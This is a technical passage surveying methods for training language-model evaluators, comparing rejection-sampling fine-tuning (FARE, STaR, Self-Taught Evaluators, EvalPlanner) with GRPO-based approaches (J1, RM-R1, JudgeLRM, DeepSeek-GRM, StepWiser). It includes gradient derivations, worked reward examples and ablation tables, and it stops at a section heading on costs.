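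Each batch holds 50,000 items for the 8-billion-parameter FARE and 250,000 for the 20-billion-parameter one, so a pass through the dataset takes about 50 rounds for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. Large batches save time because the team switches less often between generating judgments and training on them. But at 128 examples per training step, a round on 250,000 kept judgments lasts about 1,950 steps, and by the end the evaluator is learning from judgments that a much earlier version wrote. Xu and colleagues call the method "semi-online" for this reason. They preferred it to reinforcement learning, which they consider too slow and too computationally demanding for a dataset of this size.

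### Earlier versions of the loop

The loop comes from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used it to teach a 6-billion-parameter model to solve problems. Given a few worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each training question, then trained on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. It reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. This was 12.5 points higher than the same model fine-tuned on answers alone, and close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. *Generative Reward Models* (2024), which applies the loop to judging, stresses that the method needs no correct rationales to start from.

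STaR stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because failed questions provide no training text. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the answer from the prompt before training. FARE omits this step, which for an evaluator would mean asking the model to defend a verdict it had just been given.

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) samples several outputs per prompt and keeps those that a reward model scores highest. FARE does not need a reward model because a program can check whether a verdict is correct.

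| Method | Attempts per item | What training uses | Where each round starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus another with a hint if it fails | Correct attempts | Original model |
| RAFT | Several | Highest-scoring attempts | Current model |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | 15 | One correct judgment | Original model |
| EvalPlanner | 40 | Correct and incorrect judgments, in pairs | Current model |
| FARE | 4 | One correct judgment | Current model |

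In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to judging without any human preference labels. They took 20,582 user requests that called for reasoning and had a model answer each one. The model then wrote a slightly different request and a good answer to it. That second answer should be the worse response to the original request, so each pair comes with a preference label. In one comparison, evaluators trained this way scored about three points higher on RewardBench than those trained on pairs where the model was asked for a bad answer directly.

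Over five rounds, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. Most of that gain, 8.5 of the 12.9 points, came in the first round, when a different model, Mixtral, wrote the judgments. That round brought the score to 83.9%. When Llama wrote the first round's judgments itself, the score reached only 80.0% or 81.4%, depending on which model had written the answers. The later gains were also narrow. Between the first round and the fifth, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 84.2% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions but fell from 82.6% to 81.0% on its reasoning questions. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, another set of chatbot answers, barely changed after the first round.

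EvalPlanner, also from Meta, adds a planning stage (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*). The evaluator first reads only the user's request and writes a plan for judging answers to it. It then sees the two answers, carries out the plan and gives a verdict. For each item, the team sampled five plans and had the evaluator carry out each one eight times, four times in each order of the answers. They then trained the evaluator with one round of supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments, followed by two rounds of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect judgments that share a plan.

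Saha and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that resampling judgments from the updated model helps. One round of DPO on 5,000 pairs gave 92.3% on RewardBench, and one round on all 22,000 pairs gave only 92.5%. Splitting the same 22,000 pairs into a round of 5,000 and a round of 17,000, with the updated model writing the judgments for the second round, gave 93.9%.

A smaller experiment suggests that incorrect judgments are useful for training. Supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments raised RewardBench accuracy from 84.0% to 86.8%, barely more than training on verdicts alone did (86.2%). Adding DPO, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect judgments, raised it to 90.5%. But the supervised stage used one judgment per item while DPO used many pairs per item, so some of the 3.7-point gain may come from more training text.

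Xu and colleagues criticize both Meta methods for their limited range. Each makes pairs from fewer than 25,000 questions with answers from a fixed generator, and the procedure can't produce step-level data.

### How this relates to reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on filtered text and reinforcement learning sound like different things, but for the first training step of a round the difference comes down to a single factor. Let p be the probability that one sampled judgment ends in the correct verdict. It is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct judgments y. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

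∇p = Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = p × E[∇log π(y | x) given that y is correct]

with the sum again over correct judgments. Dividing by p shows that training on one correct judgment moves the parameters, on average, along ∇p / p. The item supplies a correct judgment only if at least one of the K attempts succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The expected gradient for an item is therefore

[(1 − (1 − p)^K) / p] × ∇p

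Reinforcement learning that maximises only the share of correct verdicts follows ∇p, where p is the probability of a correct verdict on an item. Rejection sampling follows the same direction for each item but weights the items unequally. With K = 4 samples per item, the weight is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³.

| Chance of a correct verdict, p | Chance that the item survives | Weight on ∇p |
|---|---|---|
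| 5% | 18.5% | 3.71 |
| 25% | 68.4% | 2.73 |
| 50% | 93.8% | 1.88 |
| 75% | 99.6% | 1.33 |
| 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 |

Hard items thus get up to four times the weight of easy ones. They pass the filter less often, but training on a rare correct judgment changes p by more. An item that the evaluator never judges correctly has no effect.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result for a method that averages over all correct samples, which has the same expectation as picking one at random. As K grows, the weight approaches 1/p, and the method then maximises log p, the usual objective of supervised learning. *RL2ML* (2026) places ordinary reinforcement learning (weight 1) and maximum likelihood (weight 1/p) at opposite ends of a family of methods, and FARE's K = 4 falls between them. *ANCORA* (2026) writes the gradient as the maximum-likelihood gradient multiplied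 by the survival probability, which is the chance of at least one success.

Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight helps. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that log p is the right objective whenever answers are either right or wrong, and reports that on maths its models used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the same objective for rejection sampling but see no reason to prefer it to plain p. They argue that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum either way, and that the best weighting will depend on the task.

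When training an evaluator, giving more weight to hard items also gives more weight to mislabelled ones. A good evaluator will rarely agree with a wrong label, so p is low and the weight is high. Maths tasks with reliable answer keys mostly avoid this problem.

The sum in this derivation leaves out wrong judgments, so nothing pushes the evaluator away from the particular mistakes in them. Wrong judgments become less likely only because correct ones become more likely. The formula is exact only for the first step of a round, when the evaluator being trained is still the one that wrote the judgments.

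### A test on maths problems

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, measured how much accuracy models lose when training ignores incorrect answers. They trained two models to solve maths problems, sampling four answers per problem, and averaged accuracy over three tests.

| Training method | Learns from wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
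| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Reinforce is the basic form of reinforcement learning, here with a reward of +1 or −1. RAFT++ corrects RAFT for stale samples by rescaling each token's update according to how far the token's probability has shifted since sampling, and by capping that rescaling. With these corrections, training on correct answers alone nearly matches GRPO.

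This is encouraging for FARE, though the two recipes differ. RAFT keeps all the correct answers to a problem, so its expected gradient is K∇p, with the same weight for every problem. These results therefore don't test the emphasis on hard items that comes from keeping only one correct answer, as FARE does. The corrections in RAFT++ added 3.8 points for the Qwen model when fresh answers were drawn every 1,024 problems. FARE's published objective has no such corrections, and its batches are about 50 and 240 times as large, so it may be losing some accuracy to stale judgments.

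The training curves show a weakness that is barely visible in the final scores. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the model's outputs became less varied. Training only on correct outputs soon makes a model repeat the approaches that have already worked. For an evaluator, p would drift towards 0 or 1 on most items, so four attempts would rarely find a correct judgment that one attempt would have missed.

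Discarding failures can also improve training. Reinforce improved markedly when Xiong and colleagues removed the problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, and they attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to ignoring these problems. FARE drops items on which every sampled judgment is wrong from the start.

### The coin-flip problem

A verdict is often easier to guess than the answer to a maths problem. An evaluator that picks "A" or "B" at random gets all four attempts at an item wrong with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so the filter keeps 15 in 16 items. From 250,000 two-way items, the evaluator would produce about 234,000 judgments with correct verdicts, but their critiques would have no bearing on which answer is better.

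| Task | Possible verdicts | Items that survive pure guessing, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison or verification | 2 | 93.8% |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 59.0% |
| First wrong step in a ten-step solution, or none | 11 | 31.7% |

Real evaluators do better than coin flips, but the filter doesn't help them much either. An evaluator that judges 40% of comparisons correctly every time and guesses on the other 60% has an accuracy of 70%. With repeated attempts, the filter keeps all 40 of the reliably judged items out of 100 and about 56 of the 60 guessed ones, so 58% of the training critiques come from guessing, compared with 60% before filtering. A single attempt per item would have reduced that share to 43%. Extra attempts add hard items that the evaluator can sometimes work out, but they add lucky guesses just as readily.

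Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge in the STaR paper that many poor rationales get through when random guesses are often correct, as with binary decisions. In an example from *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and two nearly identical answers both correctly give 35%. The judgment prefers the first because it says "percentage difference" where the second says "percentage calculation". This reason is weak, but Wang and colleagues present the judgment as a training example.

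When an evaluator writes both sound and unsound critiques for the same kind of item, the sound ones reach the correct verdict more often, so the filter keeps a larger share of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this argument for GRPO, where the push towards sound reasoning is proportional to α − β. Here α is the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β is the chance that unsound reasoning does. The same logic applies to rejection sampling. Suppose 40% of critiques are sound and α = 1. If β = 0.05, as on a problem that is hard to guess, 93% of the judgments that pass the filter are sound. If β = 0.5, as on a two-way choice, only 57% are. If training on those judgments led the evaluator to write sound critiques 57% of the time, the next round would raise the share to 73% and the one after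 that to 84%. Repetition can therefore improve the critiques, but slowly, and only for items that the evaluator can sometimes reason about correctly.

### Direct judgments

One step in FARE's recipe happens to limit the damage. After filtering, Xu and colleagues delete the critique from 40% of the kept judgments for the smaller model and 60% for the larger, and change the prompt to ask for the verdict alone. Their stated aim, as with SFR-Judge, is to concentrate the training signal on the verdict. But the evaluator also can't learn bad reasoning from a judgment without a critique, and the verdict is as reliable as the label, however the evaluator reached it.

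The conversion to direct judgments comes after the filter, so items with four wrong verdicts are left out even though their labels are known. Leaving them out may protect FARE from mislabelled items, but it also removes the items that would correct its most consistent errors.

Xu and colleagues tried five shares of direct judgments. Each cell gives the average over five pairwise benchmarks, followed by the ProcessBench score.

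| Share of direct judgments | 8B model | 20B model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.4 / 52.1 | 72.5 / 83.6 |
| 40% | 61.1 / 58.0 | 70.8 / 82.5 |
| 50% | 61.6 / 56.9 | 72.0 / 83.0 |
| 60% | 62.3 / 54.7 | 72.6 / 84.4 |
| 70% | 62.7 / 56.5 | 71.6 / 84.7 |

The results show no clear pattern beyond a slight rise in the small model's pairwise score. That model's combined average is 0.01 points higher at 40% than at 70%. The paper reports the 20B model's scores at 60% as those of the finished FARE-20B, so the team chose the setting on the same benchmarks it uses to present the model. This probably makes the headline figures slightly too high.

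The larger model was trained from gpt-oss-20B, which writes private reasoning before its visible response, so deleting only the critique would still leave reasoning before the verdict. Removing the private reasoning as well raised the pairwise average from 67.8 to 69.8 and the ProcessBench score from 81.6 to 82.6.

### Easy items first, and a warm-up

FARE also uses the four attempts per item as a rough measure of difficulty to order the training data. Within each batch, the evaluator trains first on items where all four verdicts were correct and last on items where only one was. Compared with random order, this raised the 8B model's ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0 but slightly lowered its pairwise average, from 61.5 to 61.1.

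The coin-flip problem plausibly explains the contrast. On a two-way choice, one success in four may only mean that the evaluator was guessing, so the ordering is partly arbitrary. The exact step of an error is much harder to guess, so the number of successes is more informative about the item. However, the 4.6-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks. In the test of direct judgments, the same model's ProcessBench score moved between 52.1 and 58.0 with no clear pattern, which suggests that training runs have unexplained differences of several points.

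Rejection sampling can only select from judgments the evaluator already produces, so the starting model matters a good deal. The larger FARE started from gpt-oss-20B as released. For the smaller one, Xu and colleagues judged that the released Qwen3-8B had already been trained too much to train further, a view they also found in public comments from Qwen's developers. So they started from the base model and first trained it on a larger model's judgments, using one round of rejection sampling.

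| Benchmark | After warm-up | FARE-8B | Released Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 48.3 | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 40.6 | 51.1 | 43.6 |
| PPE correctness | 60.5 | 63.8 | 64.8 |
| RM-Bench | 78.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| ProcessBench | 38.3 | 63.5 | 56.7 |

The loop added 25 points to the warm-up model's score on ProcessBench and about 10 on ReasoningJudgeBench. Compared with the released Qwen3-8B, FARE-8B scores only about 7 points higher on each, and slightly lower on PPE and RM-Bench. Xu and colleagues publish no scores for a run that starts from the released Qwen3-8B, so their results don't show whether starting from the base model was necessary. They suspect that a short phase of general training before the judging data would have helped.

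## How does reinforcement learning train an evaluator?

Like rejection sampling, reinforcement learning trains an evaluator on judgments it wrote itself, so the data must include correct verdicts but not critiques. Reinforcement learning also uses the wrong judgments, which rejection sampling discards. The evaluator judges the same item several times, and a program scores each verdict against the correct one. Training then makes the judgments that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

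### Judging as a task with a checkable answer

Developers first used reinforcement learning with checkable answers on maths and code, where a program can check the result. An essay has no answer key, but once somebody has recorded which of two essays is better, a program can check whether the evaluator's answer, "A" or "B", matches the record. Developers can therefore also use this method to train evaluators on chat and creative writing.

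The evaluator takes the place of the model that solves the maths problem, and its output is the whole judgment, critique included. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, write the quantity to maximise as

E[R] − β KL(evaluator ‖ reference model)

where R is the reward for a judgment and the reference model is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the evaluator's output has drifted from that copy, and β sets the price of drifting.

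The reward depends only on the verdict, so a critique that correctly picks A by luck still gets the same reward as one that finds the actual error in B.

### GRPO, step by step

Nearly all the evaluators in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods such as PPO train a second model to predict the reward, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of samples instead.

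1. The evaluator writes G judgments of the same input. J1 uses 5, and most of the others use 4 or 8.
2. A program gives each judgment a reward rᵢ, for example 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each judgment gets an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in judgments with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one.

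Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, trained their judges with this objective:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₗ { min(ρᵢₗ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₗ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) } ]

Here yᵢ is the i-th judgment, |yᵢ| is its length in tokens, and ρᵢₗ is the current probability of its l-th token divided by that token's probability when the evaluator wrote the judgment. This ratio starts at 1. With ε_high = 0.3, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a token in a good judgment has become 30% more likely. This keeps a single batch from changing the evaluator too much.

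In the item from the previous section, the correct verdict is "A" and the four judgments end in A, B, A and A. The rewards are therefore 1, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each correct judgment has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.58, and the wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.73. The rare mistake thus gets three times the weight of each correct judgment, with the opposite sign.

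| Correct judgments out of 4 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | What FARE's rejection sampling does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | Drops the item |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | Trains on the correct one |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | Trains on one of the two |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 | Trains on one of the three |
| 4 | 0 | – | Trains on one of the four |

If all four verdicts are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the item affects training only through the KL penalty. Rejection sampling also discards items with no correct judgment, but it keeps training on items the evaluator already gets right every time.

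The two methods also weight items differently. Let p again be the chance of a correct verdict and ∇p its gradient. If k of the G judgments are correct, the expected GRPO update for the item, ignoring the division by length, is √(k(G − k)) / (G p(1 − p)) times ∇p. For G = 4, the average weight on ∇p over k is 1.73(p² + (1 − p)²) + 3p(1 − p).

| Chance of a correct verdict, p | Groups with no signal | GRPO weight on ∇p | Rejection-sampling weight |
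|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 1.71 | 3.71 |
| 25% | 32% | 1.65 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 13% | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| 75% | 32% | 1.65 | 1.33 |
| 95% | 81% | 1.71 | 1.05 |

With four samples per item, GRPO gives hard and easy items almost the same weight on average, whereas rejection sampling gives the hardest items about 3.5 times as much weight as the easiest. Mislabelled items should therefore affect GRPO less when groups are small. This advantage shrinks as groups grow, because GRPO's weight approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a sampled judgment matches the label. That weight is 2 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95.

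When the evaluator is right 95% of the time, it learns nothing from about four groups in five, so the computation used to generate them is wasted (see the column on groups without signal).

### J1's recipe

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO, without first fine-tuning them on example judgments. They reused the 22,000 synthetic pairs made for EvalPlanner so they could compare reinforcement learning with DPO on the same data.

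Of the 22,000 prompts, 17,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For these prompts, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the request, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. If a user asks for a three-day plan for Rome with small children, for example, the worse answer might be a good plan for a couple. The other 5,000 prompts are competition problems from the MATH dataset, and their worse answers are sampled solutions that don't reach the known result.

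The MATH labels are as reliable as the answer key. The WildChat labels are correct only if an answer to the altered request serves the user worse, which will sometimes be false when the alteration is slight.

Each pair of responses appears in both orders within the same batch. The prompt asks the evaluator to set out its criteria, compare the two responses and, where helpful, write a reference answer before giving its verdict. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter reward that requires a correct verdict in both orders, and J4R also trains against order bias. The evaluator writes five judgments per prompt, and its reasoning settles at around 500 tokens during training.

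The training pairs have no score labels, so the variant that scores one response at a time has to learn from which response is better. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair, had the evaluator score the two responses separately from 0 to 10, and gave a reward of 1 if the better response got the higher score. Scores of 7.5 and 6.0 earn the same reward as 3.1 and 2.9. Because the reward depends only on the order of the scores, their absolute level is no better anchored than that of a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores.

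### Changes to J1's reward and prompt

Whitehouse and colleagues trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter J1. FollowBenchEval, one of their six benchmarks, has 205 pairs and tests whether responses obey several constraints at once.

| Version | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 | 61.5 |
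| With a penalty for wrong verdicts | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 | 60.4 |
| With a reward for correct format | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 | 60.9 |
| Prompt to plan first, then judge | 44.3 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 61.7 |

The averages differ by at most 1.3 points. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the plain reward works best and that J1 is robust to the choice of prompt.

The penalty should make almost no difference. If a wrong verdict gets a reward of −1 instead of 0, the rewards in the worked example become 1, −1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.866, and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Only judgments without a readable verdict could be affected, if the two schemes score them differently.

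So the second row is close to a repeat of the first run with different random samples, yet its scores still differ by 2.9 points on JudgeBench, 2.6 on RM-Bench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. Throughout this literature, differences of two or three points between single training runs, and larger ones on small benchmarks, are therefore weak evidence that a change to the training recipe had an effect.

The KL penalty is another design choice. Removing it lowered the 8B model's score on RM-Bench by 3.6 points and changed its scores on the other five benchmarks by less than a point. Whitehouse and colleagues set it to zero for the 70B model to encourage exploration. Adding a bonus for varied output lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks and made the critiques longer and more repetitive.

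### Finer rewards than right or wrong

A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't reflect how far off a judgment was. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a graded reward instead, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by GRPO alone on 100,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The reward adds up points for format, for putting the responses in the right order, for closeness to GPT-4's scores, and for a gap between the two scores at least as wide as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave 8 and 5, some possible outputs would earn these rewards:

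| Scores from the evaluator | Format | Order | Closeness | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5 and 8 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The order term counts most toward the reward, and the closeness and gap terms distinguish between judgments that give the same order. GRPO can therefore still learn from differences in reward when all the verdicts in a group are correct. Removing those two terms lowered the 7B model's agreement with human labels from 78.3% to 75.8% on PandaLM, a test of about 1,000 comparisons. Adding a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens left agreement at 78.3% but lowered the F1 score from 75.1 to 71.3.

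The Meta and Yale judges rate one response from 0 to 9, and their reward is 1 − (error)²/81, or −1 for an invalid score. A rating that is off by one point gets 0.988 and one that is off by three gets 0.889, so the penalty looks very lenient. GRPO removes this leniency because it normalizes rewards within each group of judgments. If three of four judgments are exactly right and the fourth is off by one point, the advantages are +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the fourth were off by nine. Graded rewards change the training only when a group contains at least three different reward levels, or when they separate judgments that a right-or-wrong reward would have scored the same.

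*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba, added a penalty for bad format and a term for the strength of the preference, which the evaluator rates from 1 to 3, to the reward for a correct verdict. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, leaving out the strength term lowered RewardBench accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.5%, but raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 74.8%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were best without the strength term.

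Removing Think-J's format penalty lowered the 32B model's score from 90.5% to 79.4%. In contrast, J1 found no benefit from a format reward, and RM-R1 found no significant difference, which it attributes to earlier fine-tuning that had already taught the format. Think-J also had a fine-tuning stage, so this may not explain the different results. Think-J's output has an extra field for preference strength, which gives the model another way to get the format wrong and may explain the larger effect, but the paper does not test this.

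### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

J1 and JudgeLRM apply reinforcement learning directly to an ordinary chat model. RM-R1, from the University of Illinois and other universities, adds a distillation step first. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet receive 8,700 comparisons with the correct verdicts and write reasoning that justifies those verdicts. RM-R1 fine-tunes the evaluator on this reasoning, then trains it with GRPO on general preference data, code and maths, using a reward of +1 or −1.

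The RM-R1 prompt has the evaluator classify each question as chat or reasoning. For a chat question, the evaluator writes a weighted rubric and applies it. For a reasoning question, it first solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its solution. Chen and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
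| None | 85.8% |
| GRPO alone | 89.5% |
| GRPO with rubrics | 90.1% |
| GRPO with rubrics and question types | 90.8% |
| Distillation, then GRPO with both (RM-R1) | 91.4% |

They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained and distillation for only 0.6, about one standard error on a benchmark of 3,000 pairs. The stronger evidence for distillation is training stability. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward fell sharply near the end of training without distillation but rose smoothly with it.

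Chen and colleagues also give an example of what distillation changes. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The model trained without distillation picks chatbot A's tidy list. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, marks "vision loss" and coloured skin lesions as atypical symptoms, and picks chatbot B. RM-R1's judgment addresses the medical content, though one of its criticisms is doubtful, since damage to eyesight is a known complication of the disease.

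Huang and colleagues needed even fewer examples, only 707. They started with 10,000 labelled comparisons, kept those that a judge model got wrong at least once in three tries, and removed near-duplicates. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the judgments. They kept only its closing explanations and discarded the long reasoning before them, because they thought one decisive point was enough for most comparisons. The results on the Llama model support this. After GRPO, its RewardBench accuracy was 80.8% with no fine-tuning first, 78.7% with fine-tuning on the full reasoning, and 84.1% with fine-tuning on the short explanations.

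RM-R1 (Chen et al.) provides some evidence to the contrary. Its 14-billion-parameter evaluator became more accurate as the token limit, applied in both training and testing, rose from 512 to 8,192. The model had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's output, so a 512-token limit would often have cut its reasoning short. The right length probably depends on how the starting model reasons.

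Think-J also has an offline version that replaces GRPO with DPO. A second model, the critic, receives a comparison and a verdict and writes reasoning to support that verdict. The critic is always given the verdict opposite to the judge's, so every item yields a pair of one right and one wrong judgment, even if the judge always gets that item right. With the same data, the offline version reached 83.2% on the Llama model and 83.3% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 84.1% and 85.3% for GRPO. DPO on pairs sampled from the judge itself reached 81.2% and 81.7%. GRPO therefore beat the best offline version by one or two points, about as much as J1's runs varied by chance.

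Reinforcement learning may add little to a judge already distilled from a strong teacher. In the Meta and Yale study, Liu and colleagues found that GRPO improved their distilled judges mainly by fixing formatting problems. After fine-tuning, 5% to 10% of outputs repeated themselves or never stopped, and GRPO reduced that share to below 1%.

### Written principles and weighted votes

DeepSeek-GRM is an evaluator DeepSeek built to score any number of responses at once. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train it to first write principles, which are criteria suited to the particular question and responses. It then writes a critique based on these principles and gives each response a score from 1 to 10.

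The idea of training a model to write better principles came from a small test. Principles that Google's Gemma-2-27B wrote for itself raised its accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 59.1% to 64.0%. When the team instead used GPT-4o's principles and kept only those that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 68.0%. This larger gain is partly circular because the filter used the test questions' labels, but it suggested that such training would be worthwhile.

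Training has two stages. The first, which Liu and colleagues call rejective fine-tuning, resembles FARE's filter, except that it also removes items that are too easy. An older DeepSeek model judges each item three times, and the team discards wrong judgments and drops any item judged correctly all three times. For items the model fails to judge correctly, they add the right answer to the prompt and sample once more. With this hint, the model sometimes skips the reasoning and just gives the answer. The stage uses 186,000 judgments and 1.07 million examples of general instructions.

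The second stage trains the evaluator with GRPO on 237,000 samples, generating four judgments for each. A judgment earns +1 if it gives the best response the single highest score or, when there is only one response, if it gives that response the correct score. Otherwise it earns −1. A fairly large KL penalty (β = 0.08), rather than a format reward, keeps the format intact. With smaller values, the evaluator tended to collapse on some kinds of question, such as ordinary chat.

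Liu and colleagues' ablation is one of the most informative because they tested each stage with and without the other. The figures are averages across four benchmarks.

| | Without GRPO | With GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without rejective fine-tuning | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| With rejective fine-tuning | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Either stage alone adds about 2.7 points and the two together add 3.8, so they seem to have largely overlapping effects, at least at this scale. Having the evaluator write principles also helps, since the fully trained evaluator's score falls to 67.5 without them.

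GRPO also increased the benefit of voting. DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same responses many times and add up the scores, which evens out errors and allows finer distinctions than a ten-point scale. With one randomly sampled judgment, the evaluator scores 67.8 before GRPO and 67.9 after. With eight, it scores 69.3 before and 70.6 after. Reinforcement learning apparently made the errors of separate judgments less alike, so more of them cancel out.

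A second, "meta" reward model then reads each finished judgment, including its principles and critique, and predicts whether it is correct. Adding up only the 16 highest-rated of 32 judgments gives 72.8, compared with 71.0 for all 32. This improvement takes a lot of compute, since each verdict now requires 32 judgments and 32 checks.

### Judging one step at a time

All of these methods need labels for what they judge, and labels for single steps of a solution are scarce. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) computed them. Its generator first learned to divide its maths solutions into coherent chunks, about six per solution instead of the ten that line breaks would give. It then completed the solution 16 times from the end of each chunk. The share of completions that reach the right answer estimates how promising the solution is at that point.

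The simplest rule labels a chunk as good if at least one completion succeeds, so it accepts chunks that make success less likely but still possible. Another rule divides the success rate after the chunk by the rate before it and requires the ratio to exceed a threshold such as 0.8. A chunk that lowers the rate from 60% to 55% passes with a ratio of 0.92, and one that lowers it from 60% to 40% fails with 0.67.

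The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new one, reasons about the new chunk, and answers "Positive" or "Negative". It earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label. Xiong and colleagues then ran into the two weaknesses of GRPO with binary verdicts. The judge's output soon became less varied, so it gave the same verdict in all four samples. This made the advantages vanish, and learning stalled after about 200 steps. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 eased the problem by letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

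The training labels were also imbalanced. Under the simplest rule, 70% of the chunks from the smaller generator were labeled good, so a judge could earn an average reward of 0.7 by approving everything. Xiong and colleagues therefore balanced the data. When they skipped this step, the 7-billion-parameter judge's ProcessBench score fell from 60.5 to 47.9, even though only 56.5% of the unbalanced data was labeled good.

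| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Classifier without critiques, supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 |
| With critiques, rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 23.1 |
| Without critiques, GRPO | 34.3 |
| With critiques, GRPO (StepWiser) | 36.2 |

GRPO beats rejection sampling here by 13 points, far more than chance would explain. But Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned on a fixed set of judgments, and the training loss soon stopped falling. FARE draws new judgments from the updated evaluator after every batch, so the result is stronger evidence against one-off rejection sampling than against FARE's version.

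*OpenReward* (2025) trains an evaluator to gather evidence with external tools before it judges long answers.

### What it costs, and whether it scales

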